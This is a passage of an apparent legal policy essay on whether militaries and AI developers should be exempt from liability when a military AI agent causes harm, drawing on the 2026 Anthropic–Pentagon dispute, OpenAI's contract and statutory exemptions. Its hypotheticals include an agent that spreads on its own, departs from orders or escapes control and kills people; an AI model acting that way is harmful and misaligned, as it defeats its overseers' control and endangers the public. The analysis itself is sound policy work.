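Suppose A let the agent respond to intrusions without human approval to save time. In court, the families of the 120 dead would testify, but nobody could identify the people the agent's speed saved on other nights. Officers who expected to lose such cases might add approval steps that made the defence too slow to work. Judges also have little expertise in how much danger a country should accept in a war. The D.C. Circuit showed caution about interfering in military decisions in April 2026, when it refused to suspend a Pentagon ban on Anthropic's models. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

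This is a sound but largely redundant reason to exempt A. The discretionary function exception probably already covers a decision to put speed ahead of human approval, and the combatant activities exception covers fighting. A broader user exemption would mostly add protection for staff who broke A's own binding rules, and a judge who enforces those rules is not second-guessing the agency's judgment.

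The argument is weaker for D. Its engineers choose the training data and the tests in an office, often before any agency has asked for the model. The military usually neither orders nor authorises careless training, so the suit could go ahead under *Hencely*.

Contractors may still defend themselves by blaming the military, as Justice Alito worried. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), the government-contracts lawyer Robert Wagman suggests that Fluor try to show that the government approved its performance, at least tacitly. Hencely's case will provide some evidence of whether courts can separate a supplier's carelessness from the Army's choices. They can if the outcome depends on Fluor's sign-out sheet. But if the lawyers spend months questioning commanders about why they cleared the bomber for work, the case for a wider supplier exemption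 will be stronger.

### Keeping secrets out of court

A lawsuit can harm national security before it is decided. During discovery, when each side demands the other's documents, the victims of the blackout would ask for A's records on the agent. A hostile state could learn from those records which commands need no approval and how to trigger them. Secrecy can also be unfair to the defendant. In a case about torture at Abu Ghraib, the contractor CACI unsuccessfully objected to the government's use of the state secrets privilege, which it said had forced it to defend itself "with both hands tied behind its back", according to Bloomberg Law.

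Courts can already use the privilege to deal with this danger case by case, while an exemption would also end suits that can be decided without government secrets. Much of the evidence against D would concern how it trained and tested the model, which it may have done for all its customers. Courts often protect commercial secrets with confidentiality orders.

Secrecy also weakens the other checks on A and D. Journalists cannot examine the agent, outside researchers cannot test it, and an insurer would struggle to price a risk it could not inspect. Lawsuits therefore matter more as a check, but they are of little use if the privilege would block them.

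The government could help settle whether an exemption is needed to protect secrets by counting how many lawsuits over military equipment ended because of the state secrets privilege, and how many disclosed something harmful despite it. If harmful disclosures are rare, an exemption would protect few secrets that the privilege does not already protect.

### Whether a supplier controls what the military does

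Advocates of a supplier exemption can also argue that whoever controls a system should be liable for the harm it causes. If D cannot see A's instructions or stop the agent, making D pay for A's choices would be like making a lorry's manufacturer pay for the driver's choice of route. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is a good test of this argument because two courts had to consider how much control a developer has over a military model.

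According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all restrictions on its Claude models and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and he thought surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

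The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) traces the conflict to a January strategy memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He required "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks this wording could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

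On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

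*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. That does not match the court's account, in which only the two restrictions were still in dispute when the talks failed, and the policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations.

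### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced a deal with the Department of War. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", according to the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. OpenAI also lists three red lines, against using them for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions.

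The contract defines those limits largely by reference to existing law and policy. According to a copy of the weapons clause posted by a forum commenter, piker, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If no rule requires human control over a weapon, the clause does not seem to forbid the system from directing it independently. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, but Tillipman notes that outsiders cannot check how this works without the full text.

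After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because the ban covers only intentional use, it may not cover information about Americans that the system collects while doing something else. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

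OpenAI relies more on technology. It runs the models in the cloud behind its own "safety stack", a set of controls that includes classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses), and staff with security clearance oversee the work. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection, because it could stop a use before it happens, whereas a contract dispute would take months or years. But she says it is unclear which contract term prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use.

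| | Anthropic's Claude Gov, in the court's account | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Can the supplier see how the military uses it? | No | Yes, through its own monitoring |
| Can the supplier block a use while the model is running? | No, its limits are only contractual | Yes, through the safety stack |
| What can the supplier change after delivery? | Nothing, unless the customer accepts a new model | Its classifiers |

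### What the courts decided

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under the older statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. No one disputed the evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them.

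The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The newer statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

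MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had meant to stop hostile sabotage, and that a company does not commit sabotage by openly building safety restrictions into its product.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, while the request was still pending, Michael called Anthropic "definitely"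 a supply chain risk.

### What follows for liability

Neither court decided who would have to pay if a military model caused a disaster. But their accounts of the facts are consistent, because the developer controls how it trains the model, and after delivery the customer may control everything else. The control argument therefore supports exempting the supplier from one kind of claim. If A ran Claude Gov on its own network and the victims claimed that D should have noticed or blocked a dangerous use, D could fairly answer that it had no way to do either.

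It does not support an exemption for careless training. In both versions of the blackout, the agent's own behaviour cut the power, and D's training helped shape that behaviour. The government persuaded the D.C. Circuit that a developer's training could determine whether a defence system works, so it would be odd for the government to argue that training gives the developer too little control to be liable when a power network fails. The ruling interprets a procurement statute, so the victims could not cite it as a precedent on negligence, but its reasoning about the facts would help them.

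The control argument also counts against exempting the military. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of an advocacy group, the America First Policy Institute, and objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. If he is right, the military has the final say on how it uses the model, and if liability follows control, it should answer for those uses. A legislature that exempted both the military and the supplier would leave nobody responsible for decisions that the military had insisted on making itself.

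A supplier may be unable to end a use by withdrawing. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. If a government kept D's model in this way, the case for exempting D from claims about later uses would be very strong.

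However, a rule that bases liability on control could backfire. OpenAI says that it can monitor use and update its classifiers, so it would keep more liability than a developer that handed over its model and saw nothing afterwards. Developers would then have a reason to give up their safeguards, much as they might publish a model's weights to make later harm harder to trace. A drafter can reduce this problem by having courts consider who wanted the developer to give up control. The developer has a good excuse if the customer demanded it, but a court could treat the developer as careless for offering it to escape liability. The law should require both parties to keep their negotiating records, which would show who asked.

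### Whether a higher price is a distortion

Suppliers may also argue that the public pays in the end. If a supplier is strictly liable, it will add its expected damages to the price it charges the government, so the Treasury pays for lawsuits against the supplier even though the law protects the government from direct suits. Taxpayers would also pay for the lawyers. The Supreme Court relied partly on this reasoning in *Boyle*.

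Suppose supplying the agent costs D $100 million a year, before any precaution or damages. That is a realistic size for such a contract, since in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If D can pay in full and takes its $20 million precaution, it expects to pay $30 million a year in damages. The table assumes A takes no precaution.

| Yearly amounts | D exempt | D exempt, but A pays for D's precaution | D strictly liable |
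|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of supplying the agent | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| D's precaution | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected damages in the price | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| **Price A pays** | **$100 million** | **$120 million** | **$150 million** |
| Expected loss left with the victims | $60 million | $30 million | $0 |
| **Full cost to society** | **$160 million** | **$150 million** | **$150 million** |

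The full cost is the same in the last two columns. Adding $30 million to the price only moves an existing cost from people who might freeze in their homes to taxpayers as a whole. The higher price also gives A better information. If the agent is worth $120 million a year to A but costs society $160 million, A will buy it at $100 million and correctly decline it at $150 million.

Whether the victims or the taxpayers should bear that $30 million is a question of fairness. If the agent protects the whole country, it seems wrong for one region to bear the loss when the agent fails. A defender of exemption could reply that no country compensates everyone harmed by its defence policy, and that the victims had benefited from the protection too. That reply doesn't work for people abroad, who may get no protection from the agent and whom the Federal Tort Claims Act already excludes. The fairness argument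 mainly counts against the user exemption, because the public should pay. If the state paid the victims directly, fairness alone would not require a suit against D.

The pass-through argument is even weaker under negligence. If courts made no mistakes, a careful D would owe nothing, so the price would be $120 million, covering only the cost of care. The victims would bear the remaining $30 million.

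But the price can be higher than the cost to society. Suppose D's directors fear a single loss of $60 billion, so they charge A three times the expected damages and the price rises to $210 million. A would then turn down an agent that was worth $200 million to it and cost society only $150 million. The mark-up could be much larger, since at the rates insurers quoted to Trout, $20 billion of cover would cost about 60 times the fair premium. The best economic case for giving suppliers some protection is that the government could bear the risk itself without that mark-up.

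The price can also be too low. With its actual assets of $30 billion, D would skip its precaution and charge $130 million for an agent that cost society $160 million. A rival with only $1 billion to lose would add just $1 million for damages and charge $101 million. An agency that bought from the cheapest supplier would therefore choose the one least able to compensate victims.

A price that includes damages could influence even an agency that nobody can sue. If A took its $7 million precaution, D's expected damages would fall by $12 million, and D could cut the price by that much. A would save $5 million overall. But D would need to know that A had taken the precaution, and a supplier in Anthropic's position cannot see how the military uses its model. An independent inspector with security clearance could check whether A had taken it.

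To judge whether the price distorts procurement, Congress would need to know how much suppliers charge for the risk and how much harm they expect. If the charge is close to the expected harm, the price reflects the true cost, but if it is many times higher, liability may deprive military and intelligence agencies of useful models.

### Whether suppliers will leave

A frontier developer may find it easier to stop selling to the military than a traditional arms manufacturer would, because most of its customers are elsewhere. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. For a company of that size, $100 million a year is little reward for risking a $60 billion judgment. If every leading developer reasoned this way, A would have to use weaker models or build its own.

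The available evidence since *Hencely* consists of predictions. David Panzer, who represents contractors, told Bloomberg Law that they now face "new risk" and will raise prices if immunity, insurance and indemnities do not cover it. He also expects them to ask the government for more indemnities. Wagman thinks the decision "does not change anything". Both spoke within five days of the ruling, before contractors could have changed many bids, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how suppliers will behave.

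The early nuclear industry supports the fear that companies would withdraw if they faced liability. The available insurance had not reassured them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan give weaker evidence that companies would stay. The Defense Department warned contractors about their liability in 2008, and Fluor was still working at Bagram eight years later. But appeals courts had begun to protect battlefield contractors in 2009, so Fluor may have expected to win any lawsuit.

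Anthropic's case shows that a developer may give up military work over principle, but not that it would do so over liability. The company offered to help the department switch suppliers. The department found a replacement within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff to expect at least one competitor, probably xAI, that would do whatever the government wanted. Competition makes the military less likely to be left without a supplier. But the companies most willing to stay may be those that worry least about the harm or have the least to lose, which is another reason not to judge a liability rule only by how many suppliers remain.

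Procurement records could test whether suppliers would withdraw if they faced liability. *Hencely* mattered most for contractors working alongside the military in war zones. If those contractors submitted fewer bids or raised their prices after April 2026, while contractors bidding for similar work at home did not, the ruling was probably responsible. The same records would show whether suppliers asked for more indemnities.

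### Whether delay helps rivals

If D spent months on tests because it feared a lawsuit, a rival state could deploy a similar system first. According to Tillipman, Hegseth wrote in a January memo on procurement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. Supporters of an exemption can make the same argument about liability.

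The argument has force when a model is very valuable and soon becomes obsolete. Suppose the agent is worth $200 million a year to A and costs society $160 million a year if D takes no precaution. Waiting three months for the precaution would sacrifice $10 million, a quarter of the $40 million yearly net benefit. The precaution then saves society a net $10 million a year, so the wait pays for itself after one year of use. If the agent were worth $400 million a year, the same delay would cost $60 million and take six years of use to recover, and in a war A could reasonably refuse to wait.

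Still, much of the testing happens whether or not anyone can sue. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Liability causes harmful delay only if it adds time to that process, which the department could measure by comparing approval times for suppliers with and without an indemnity. The argument also applies mostly to emergencies, so it doesn't justify protecting a peacetime system that A had a year to test.

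### Danger and the incentive to test

Critics of exemption reply that national security uses may be the most dangerous. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, whereas an agency may need a model that finds weaknesses in foreign power networks or plans attacks. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov's monitoring cannot intervene. If A's version of the agent were twice as likely to cause a blackout, and D's precaution still halved the risk, the precaution would save $60 million a year instead of $30 million. Because the precaution would still cost $20 million, dropping it would leave society $40 million a year worse off instead of $10 million.

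Military users may also be more careful than ordinary companies. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and many military tasks, such as planning deliveries, are no more dangerous than their civilian equivalents. Comparing accidents and near misses in government and commercial use would show which effect is larger. Most of the government's records are probably secret, so an inspector or a congressional committee would have to make the comparison. Until one does, a legislature has little basis for assuming that the public needs less protection from these uses.

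A supplier exemption would also weaken D's financial reason to test its model. But liability can itself discourage testing, as Ramakrishnan argues. If nobody could sue D, it might tell A everything it knew about the model's faults, and A could then demand repairs as a condition of the contract. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box". An agency that buys such a model depends heavily on what the developer is willing to disclose.

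That reply assumes that the customer wants to hear about the faults. Anthropic told the department that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and Hegseth answered that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The department then excluded the company. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic had also refused a contract term, so the warning alone may not explain the exclusion. But a developer with similar doubts about its own model could reasonably decide not to disclose them, and an exemption from liability would give it even less reason to speak up.

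## Drawing the boundary of an exemption

A legislature that protects agency A or its supplier D has to specify where the protection ends. The same model can schedule fuel deliveries for an army and for a supermarket, and D may not know which task its model is doing. Cheverton (2025) warns in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* that the boundaries of military exemptions are porous at best when a technology has both civil and military uses. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, published her report, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored it.

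### Existing exemptions

Most of the exemptions below come from laws on safety duties, such as testing and reporting, so a drafter who copies one into a liability rule is using it for a new purpose. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 contains two exemptions, and the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act repeats one of them. The federal hacking statute exempts some government operations. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, leaves each country part of the decision about what to exempt.

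| Boundary | Text | Operative words | What the text governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | EU AI Act | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Safety duties |
| Activity | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | "lawful activity of the federal government" | Safety duties |
| Activity | Federal hacking statute | "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" | Criminal and civil liability |
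| Conflict | SB 53 | "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" | Safety duties |
| State choice | Council of Europe convention | "shall not be required to apply this Convention" | Governments' duties under the treaty |

The EU exclusion applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, so it can cover a contractor as well as an army. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose AI models, which the act regulates separately. So if A builds an exempt system on D's model, D seems to keep its duties for the model.

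The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and EU governments later proposed adding national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an advocacy group, objected in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* that nobody can define in advance which technology is exclusively for national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware nominally meant for national security but allegedly also used by law enforcement. The final wording partly addresses this, because the exemption depends on how a system is marketed or used, regardless of what it was developed for.

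But the meaning of "military purposes" is still unclear. The centre asked whether an army has a military purpose when it uses facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. *Recital 24*, an explanatory note to the act published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists humanitarian work among the purposes that bring a military system back under the act, but doesn't mention peacekeeping. It also keeps police and public security work inside the act. A post on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security. An agency looking for a bomb, for example, may be protecting both.

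SB 53's federal exemption covers any lawful activity of any federal body, not just national security work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the exemptions added by amendment. The Bonneville Power Administration, for example, is a federal agency that sells electricity from dams in the Pacific Northwest. If it ran the agent, the risk of a blackout would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk even though the work wasn't military. Yet the exemption leaves out a state's National Guard under the governor's command and the armed forces of an ally. It also doesn't mention contractors, so to claim the exemption, D would have to argue that a risk from its model was really a risk from A's activity.

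The exception in the hacking statute is the only one in the table that directly affects liability, since victims can sue under that statute only if someone violated it. The exception covers federal, state and local law enforcement agencies and US intelligence agencies. It does not list the armed forces, so a military cyber unit would have to count as part of an intelligence agency or rely on some other law.

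The contract exemption in SB 53 removes a duty only to the extent that the duty conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, took a similar approach. If a federal body gets a developer's model through a cloud provider, its contract may be with the provider, and then SB 53's exemption would not apply.

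The Council of Europe convention does not cover national defence. It lets each country decide whether to apply its rules to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law. This avoids a dispute over wording among dozens of governments, but it means each government decides how far the rules bind its own agencies.

### How a safety exemption affects lawsuits

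None of the exemptions from safety duties directly protects anyone from a lawsuit. SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies, and the EU leaves liability to other laws. But an exemption can still weaken a victim's case.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it failed to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. Victims of a military system that falls outside the AI Act can't use a breach of that Act to establish this presumption. In California, D's published safety framework has to cover catastrophic risks, but the definition of those risks excludes lawful federal activity. The victims of A's blackout might therefore find no written commitment that they could hold D to.

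The placement of an exemption matters as much as its wording. Because SB 53 puts the federal exemption inside the definition of catastrophic risk, it applies wherever the act uses that term, including in its protection for employees who report dangers. Suppose an engineer at D tells the state's Attorney General that A's lawful use of the model endangers the public. SB 53 might then not stop D from punishing her, although other employment laws might. Legislators probably did not intend this.

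The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same problem. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes lawful federal activity. The Secretary therefore couldn't suspend D's model over a risk from A's lawful use of it.

Some duties still apply because they don't depend on the definition, such as SB 53's duty to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. If the agent escaped control while working for A and someone died as a result, D would have to report it unless its contract strictly prevented it from doing so.

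The FRONTIER Act also contains a better way to protect secrets. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons can postpone the public report on it, but must still assess the model's dangers and send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time it supplies the model.

### Statutes with no military exemption

Neither SB 3444 nor the ARCH Act has a military exemption, but the omission helps D under one and hurts it under the other.

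SB 3444's shield depends on the developer's conduct, so D would have the same immunity whether the model was running for A or for grid company U. But D may be unable to publish the required safety protocol and transparency report for a secret model. The Illinois General Assembly text lets a developer redact these documents to protect the model's security, trade secrets and proprietary information, but does not list national security as a reason.

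D might also avoid the problem because the bill waives both publication requirements if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated. A secret version of a commercial model could qualify, but a model D built specifically to attack networks probably could not. The whole shield would also end if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, as the FRONTIER Act would.

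Under the ARCH Act, A, like U, would be exempt as a deployer, while D would remain strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute's ban on indemnities would also void an indemnity from A. But if a federal statute authorised the indemnity, it would presumably override the ban.

Federal law could also displace D's liability itself. The contractor defence would probably bar a claim over a feature that A had ordered. The FRONTIER Act would help D less. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would not cover strict liability for a disaster. The bill itself would shield only licensed auditors from lawsuits.

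The EU's Product Liability Directive has no military exemption. People injured by a defective AI product could sue the company that supplied it to an army, but they probably could not sue an army that built the product for its own non-commercial use. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A specification in a military contract is probably not a legal requirement, so this defence looks narrower than the American one for contractors.

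The AI LEAD Act does not appear to exempt military or intelligence systems. Whether the AI Agent Accountability Act would exempt them may depend largely on where Congress places the new liability. If Congress adds it to the federal hacking statute, that statute's existing exception for intelligence activity might apply. If Congress passes a separate law, the drafters would have to decide whether to repeat the exception.

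### Four cases at the boundary

Setting aside A's existing immunity, suppose a legislature made D and A strictly liable for the blackout but copied one of these exemptions into the rule. The Council of Europe's wording can't be tested this way because the result would depend on what each government chose.

**One model for civil and military customers.** D sells the same model to U and A, and both copies have the flaw that causes the blackout. *Recital 24* sensibly keeps a system marketed for both purposes under the AI Act but excludes its military use, so A would be exempt and D would not. But D could sell A the same model under another name, for military use only, and claim that its purpose was exclusively military. Under the wording on federal activity, A would be exempt and D could argue that it was too. Under the contract wording, D would remain liable because its contract with A did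 not require the flaw.

The word "exclusively" also has a bad effect on safety. Suppose U and A each run a network with the same risk, and a $20 million precaution by D would protect both, saving D $30 million a year in expected damages for each network. If the law exempts D for harm on A's network, D still saves $30 million on U's and takes the precaution. But if A is D's only customer for the model, the exemption leaves D with no savings, so D skips the precaution. A supplier exemption therefore reduces safety most when a model is exclusively military, because no civil customers give the developer another reason to take care.

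Suppose that after a hurricane, the army lends its licence to a civil agency, which uses the agent to restart the region's power. Under *Recital 24*, even temporary civilian use brings the system under the AI Act, and the agency should make sure that the system complies. This is the right boundary, but few agencies could carry out the checks during an emergency. D might also not know that its exemption had ended if, like Anthropic, it couldn't see the model in use. A drafter could solve this second problem by requiring the army to tell D before lending the licence.

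Suppose a developer, D, supplies a model to the army, which informally lends it to another agency. If the exemption covers federal activity, it still applies when the borrower is a federal agency but not when it is a state's emergency office, even though the risk to the public is the same. If the exemption depends on a conflict with a federal contract, it protects D only if its army contract conflicts with the liability rule, and an informal loan is unlikely to create such a conflict.

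**A model stolen from a classified network.** If a criminal gang steals the model from A's network and causes the blackout, the EU wording doesn't exempt the harm, because the gang has no military purpose. But if a hostile army steals the model and attacks the power network, it uses the model exclusively for a military purpose. The wording covers any type of entity, so read literally, it would exempt the harm the army caused, which a liability rule shouldn't do.

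The second wording avoids this problem because the thief's attack is not a lawful activity of the federal government. D might still argue that the danger came from A's lawful storage of the model. Under the contract wording, D would have an argument only about safeguards the contract ruled out, such as a way to disable the model remotely.

**Harm at home from an operation abroad.** A uses the agent to disable a foreign power network. The agent spreads through software that both countries use and cuts the power at home, killing 120 people far from the fighting. Under the EU wording, the exemption covers these deaths because A's purpose was exclusively military. Under the wording on federal activity, the result depends on whether the operation was lawful, and claimants would need A's secret orders to prove that it wasn't.

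Cheverton suggests that the law of armed conflict governs military AI in operations, while civil liability may apply elsewhere. That distinction doesn't settle this case, because an operation abroad caused a civil disaster at home. A better boundary would depend on where the harm happened. The ARCH Act considers location, but it applies if either a resident of the state suffers the harm or someone accessed the model from within the state. If A ran the operation from a state with such a law, D could be strictly liable for the blackout in the foreign country too.

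| | Exclusive purpose | Lawful federal activity | Conflict with a federal contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | A exempt, D liable unless it sells A a separate version | A exempt, D's position arguable | No exemption for the flaw |
| Borrowed licence | Exemption ends | Continues only for a federal borrower | Probably no exemption |
| Stolen model | No exemption for a gang, but perhaps for an enemy army | Probably no exemption | Only for safeguards the contract ruled out |
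| Harm at home | Exempt | Exempt if the operation was lawful | Only for what the contract required |
| Main weakness | Too wide | Too wide for civil agencies, unworkable for secret operations | Too narrow to protect A |

The contract wording gives the most sensible results for D. But D and A write the contract, and D could offer to give up monitoring to escape liability. The victims have no say in those terms. Someone other than D and the office buying the model should therefore have to approve the terms.

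### Certifying a use in advance

A certificate would replace an argument about purpose after the disaster with a written decision before it. A supplier exemption might read as follows:

> A developer is not liable under this act for harm caused by a use, or by the absence of a safeguard, that a federal agency ordered in writing under a valid certificate. This exemption does not cover harm that occurred because the model departed from the agency's orders, because the developer concealed a known danger, or because anyone else used the model.

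In the shared-model case, D would remain liable if its flaw made the agent depart from A's orders. The civil agency that borrowed the licence would need its own certificate, and a thief's use would never qualify. D would be exempt for the damage at home if A had ordered the agent to spread abroad through shared software, but liable if the agent spread on its own. The clause doesn't exempt A, so the legislature would have to decide separately whether the victims could recover from the state.

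A has to issue the certificate before the use, because after a disaster it would have a strong incentive to certify whatever protected it and its supplier. If D could count on that often enough, it would skip its precaution, just as it might if it expected the contractor defence to succeed.

When someone sues a federal employee in the United States, the Attorney General can certify that the employee was doing their job. The United States then becomes the defendant, which can leave the victim with no one to sue. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), people injured in a car accident in Colombia sued a US drug enforcement agent. The certificate would have ended their case, because the Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't allow claims against the United States for injuries abroad. The Supreme Court held that judges could review the certificate. Judicial review also makes sense for AI exemptions,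 since the government would again be certifying facts that could defeat a claim.

Under British data protection law, a minister can certify that national security requires an exemption, and the certificate is conclusive evidence of that. But a person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can cancel the certificate if the minister lacked reasonable grounds for issuing it. A similar exemption for AI would need to give families this right after a blackout, because nobody could know beforehand who would be affected.

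EU law gives another reason for review. As the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law notes, the EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* that a government can't escape EU law merely by acting to protect national security. The Center wanted the AI Act to allow a national security exemption only where it was strictly necessary and proportionate. A court could apply that test to a certificate for one programme much more easily than to everything an intelligence agency does.

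A drafter of exemption certificates could copy the detailed procedure for emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, although those orders are meant to restrict dangerous models. The Secretary of Commerce has to state the facts and reasons in writing and send each order to congressional committees within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. A final order lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. A federal court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary. The bill names the committees on commerce and the judiciary, so the drafter should add those on intelligence and the armed services.

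A ninety-day certificate would suit an emergency, but a permanent system might need a one-year certificate to avoid constant renewals. A certificate should also lapse when A changes the purpose, lends the model to someone else or installs a materially different version. Otherwise an approval for planning fuel deliveries could cover an agent that controls a power network. The statute should make D's protection depend on whether the certificate was valid when the agent acted, so that if people die a week later, their families know which rule applies.

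### A drafter's checklist

| Decision | Suggested wording or procedure | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt? | Name the agency and the supplier in separate clauses, and decide whether resellers and subcontractors count | Covering any entity with a military purpose, which could include an enemy |
| For which acts? | Uses and missing safeguards that the agency ordered in writing | Exempting everything that a federal agency lawfully does |
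| From which duties? | List them, and keep incident reports and protection for employees unless there is a specific reason to remove them | Hiding the exemption in a definition that other clauses use |
| Who certifies the use? | A senior official outside the office that buys or runs the model, before the use begins | Letting the agency certify after the harm, or letting the contract alone decide |
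| Who reviews the certificate? | A judge who can see the secret evidence, at the victims' request, and congressional committees with clearance | Making the certificate conclusive with no appeal |
| When does it lapse? | After 90 days in an emergency or a year otherwise, and whenever the user, purpose or model materially changes | Letting an old approval cover a new use |

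## Compensation and oversight when the lawsuit is removed

A lawsuit over the blackout would pay the victims, give D and A a reason to take care beforehand, and force them to disclose what went wrong. A legislature that exempts either of them has to decide how much of this to replace. The United States has tried several replacements, mostly in cases involving nuclear weapons, hazardous defence work and civilian deaths in war. They have generally been better at paying victims than at preventing harm, and some paid nothing.

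### The government as the only defendant

Between 1947 and 1963 the US government ran 21 series of nuclear tests with the help of contractors such as the University of California and Sandia. People who blamed the radiation for their illnesses later sued the contractors. Since 1984 a federal statute has put the United States in the contractors' place:

1. The contractor passes the court papers to the Attorney General.
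2. The Attorney General certifies that the suit concerns radiation from the contractor's work on the tests, and moves it to a federal court if it began in a state court.
3. The court treats the contractor's employees as federal employees and the suit as one against the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act.
4. The victims cannot sue anyone else, and the government keeps all its usual exceptions.

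The Supreme Court cited this statute in *Hencely* as 50 U.S.C. 2783, but Congress repealed that section in December 2025 and re-enacted it as 10 U.S.C. 6324, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Contractor liability for injury or loss of property* (2025). A drafter should cite the new section.

The Justice Department told Congress that these contractors differed from ordinary suppliers, as Judge Anderson (1987) recounts in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation*. They ran government-owned facilities for a purely governmental task, and the government already reimbursed them for any liability, including legal costs. The President had approved every test in advance.

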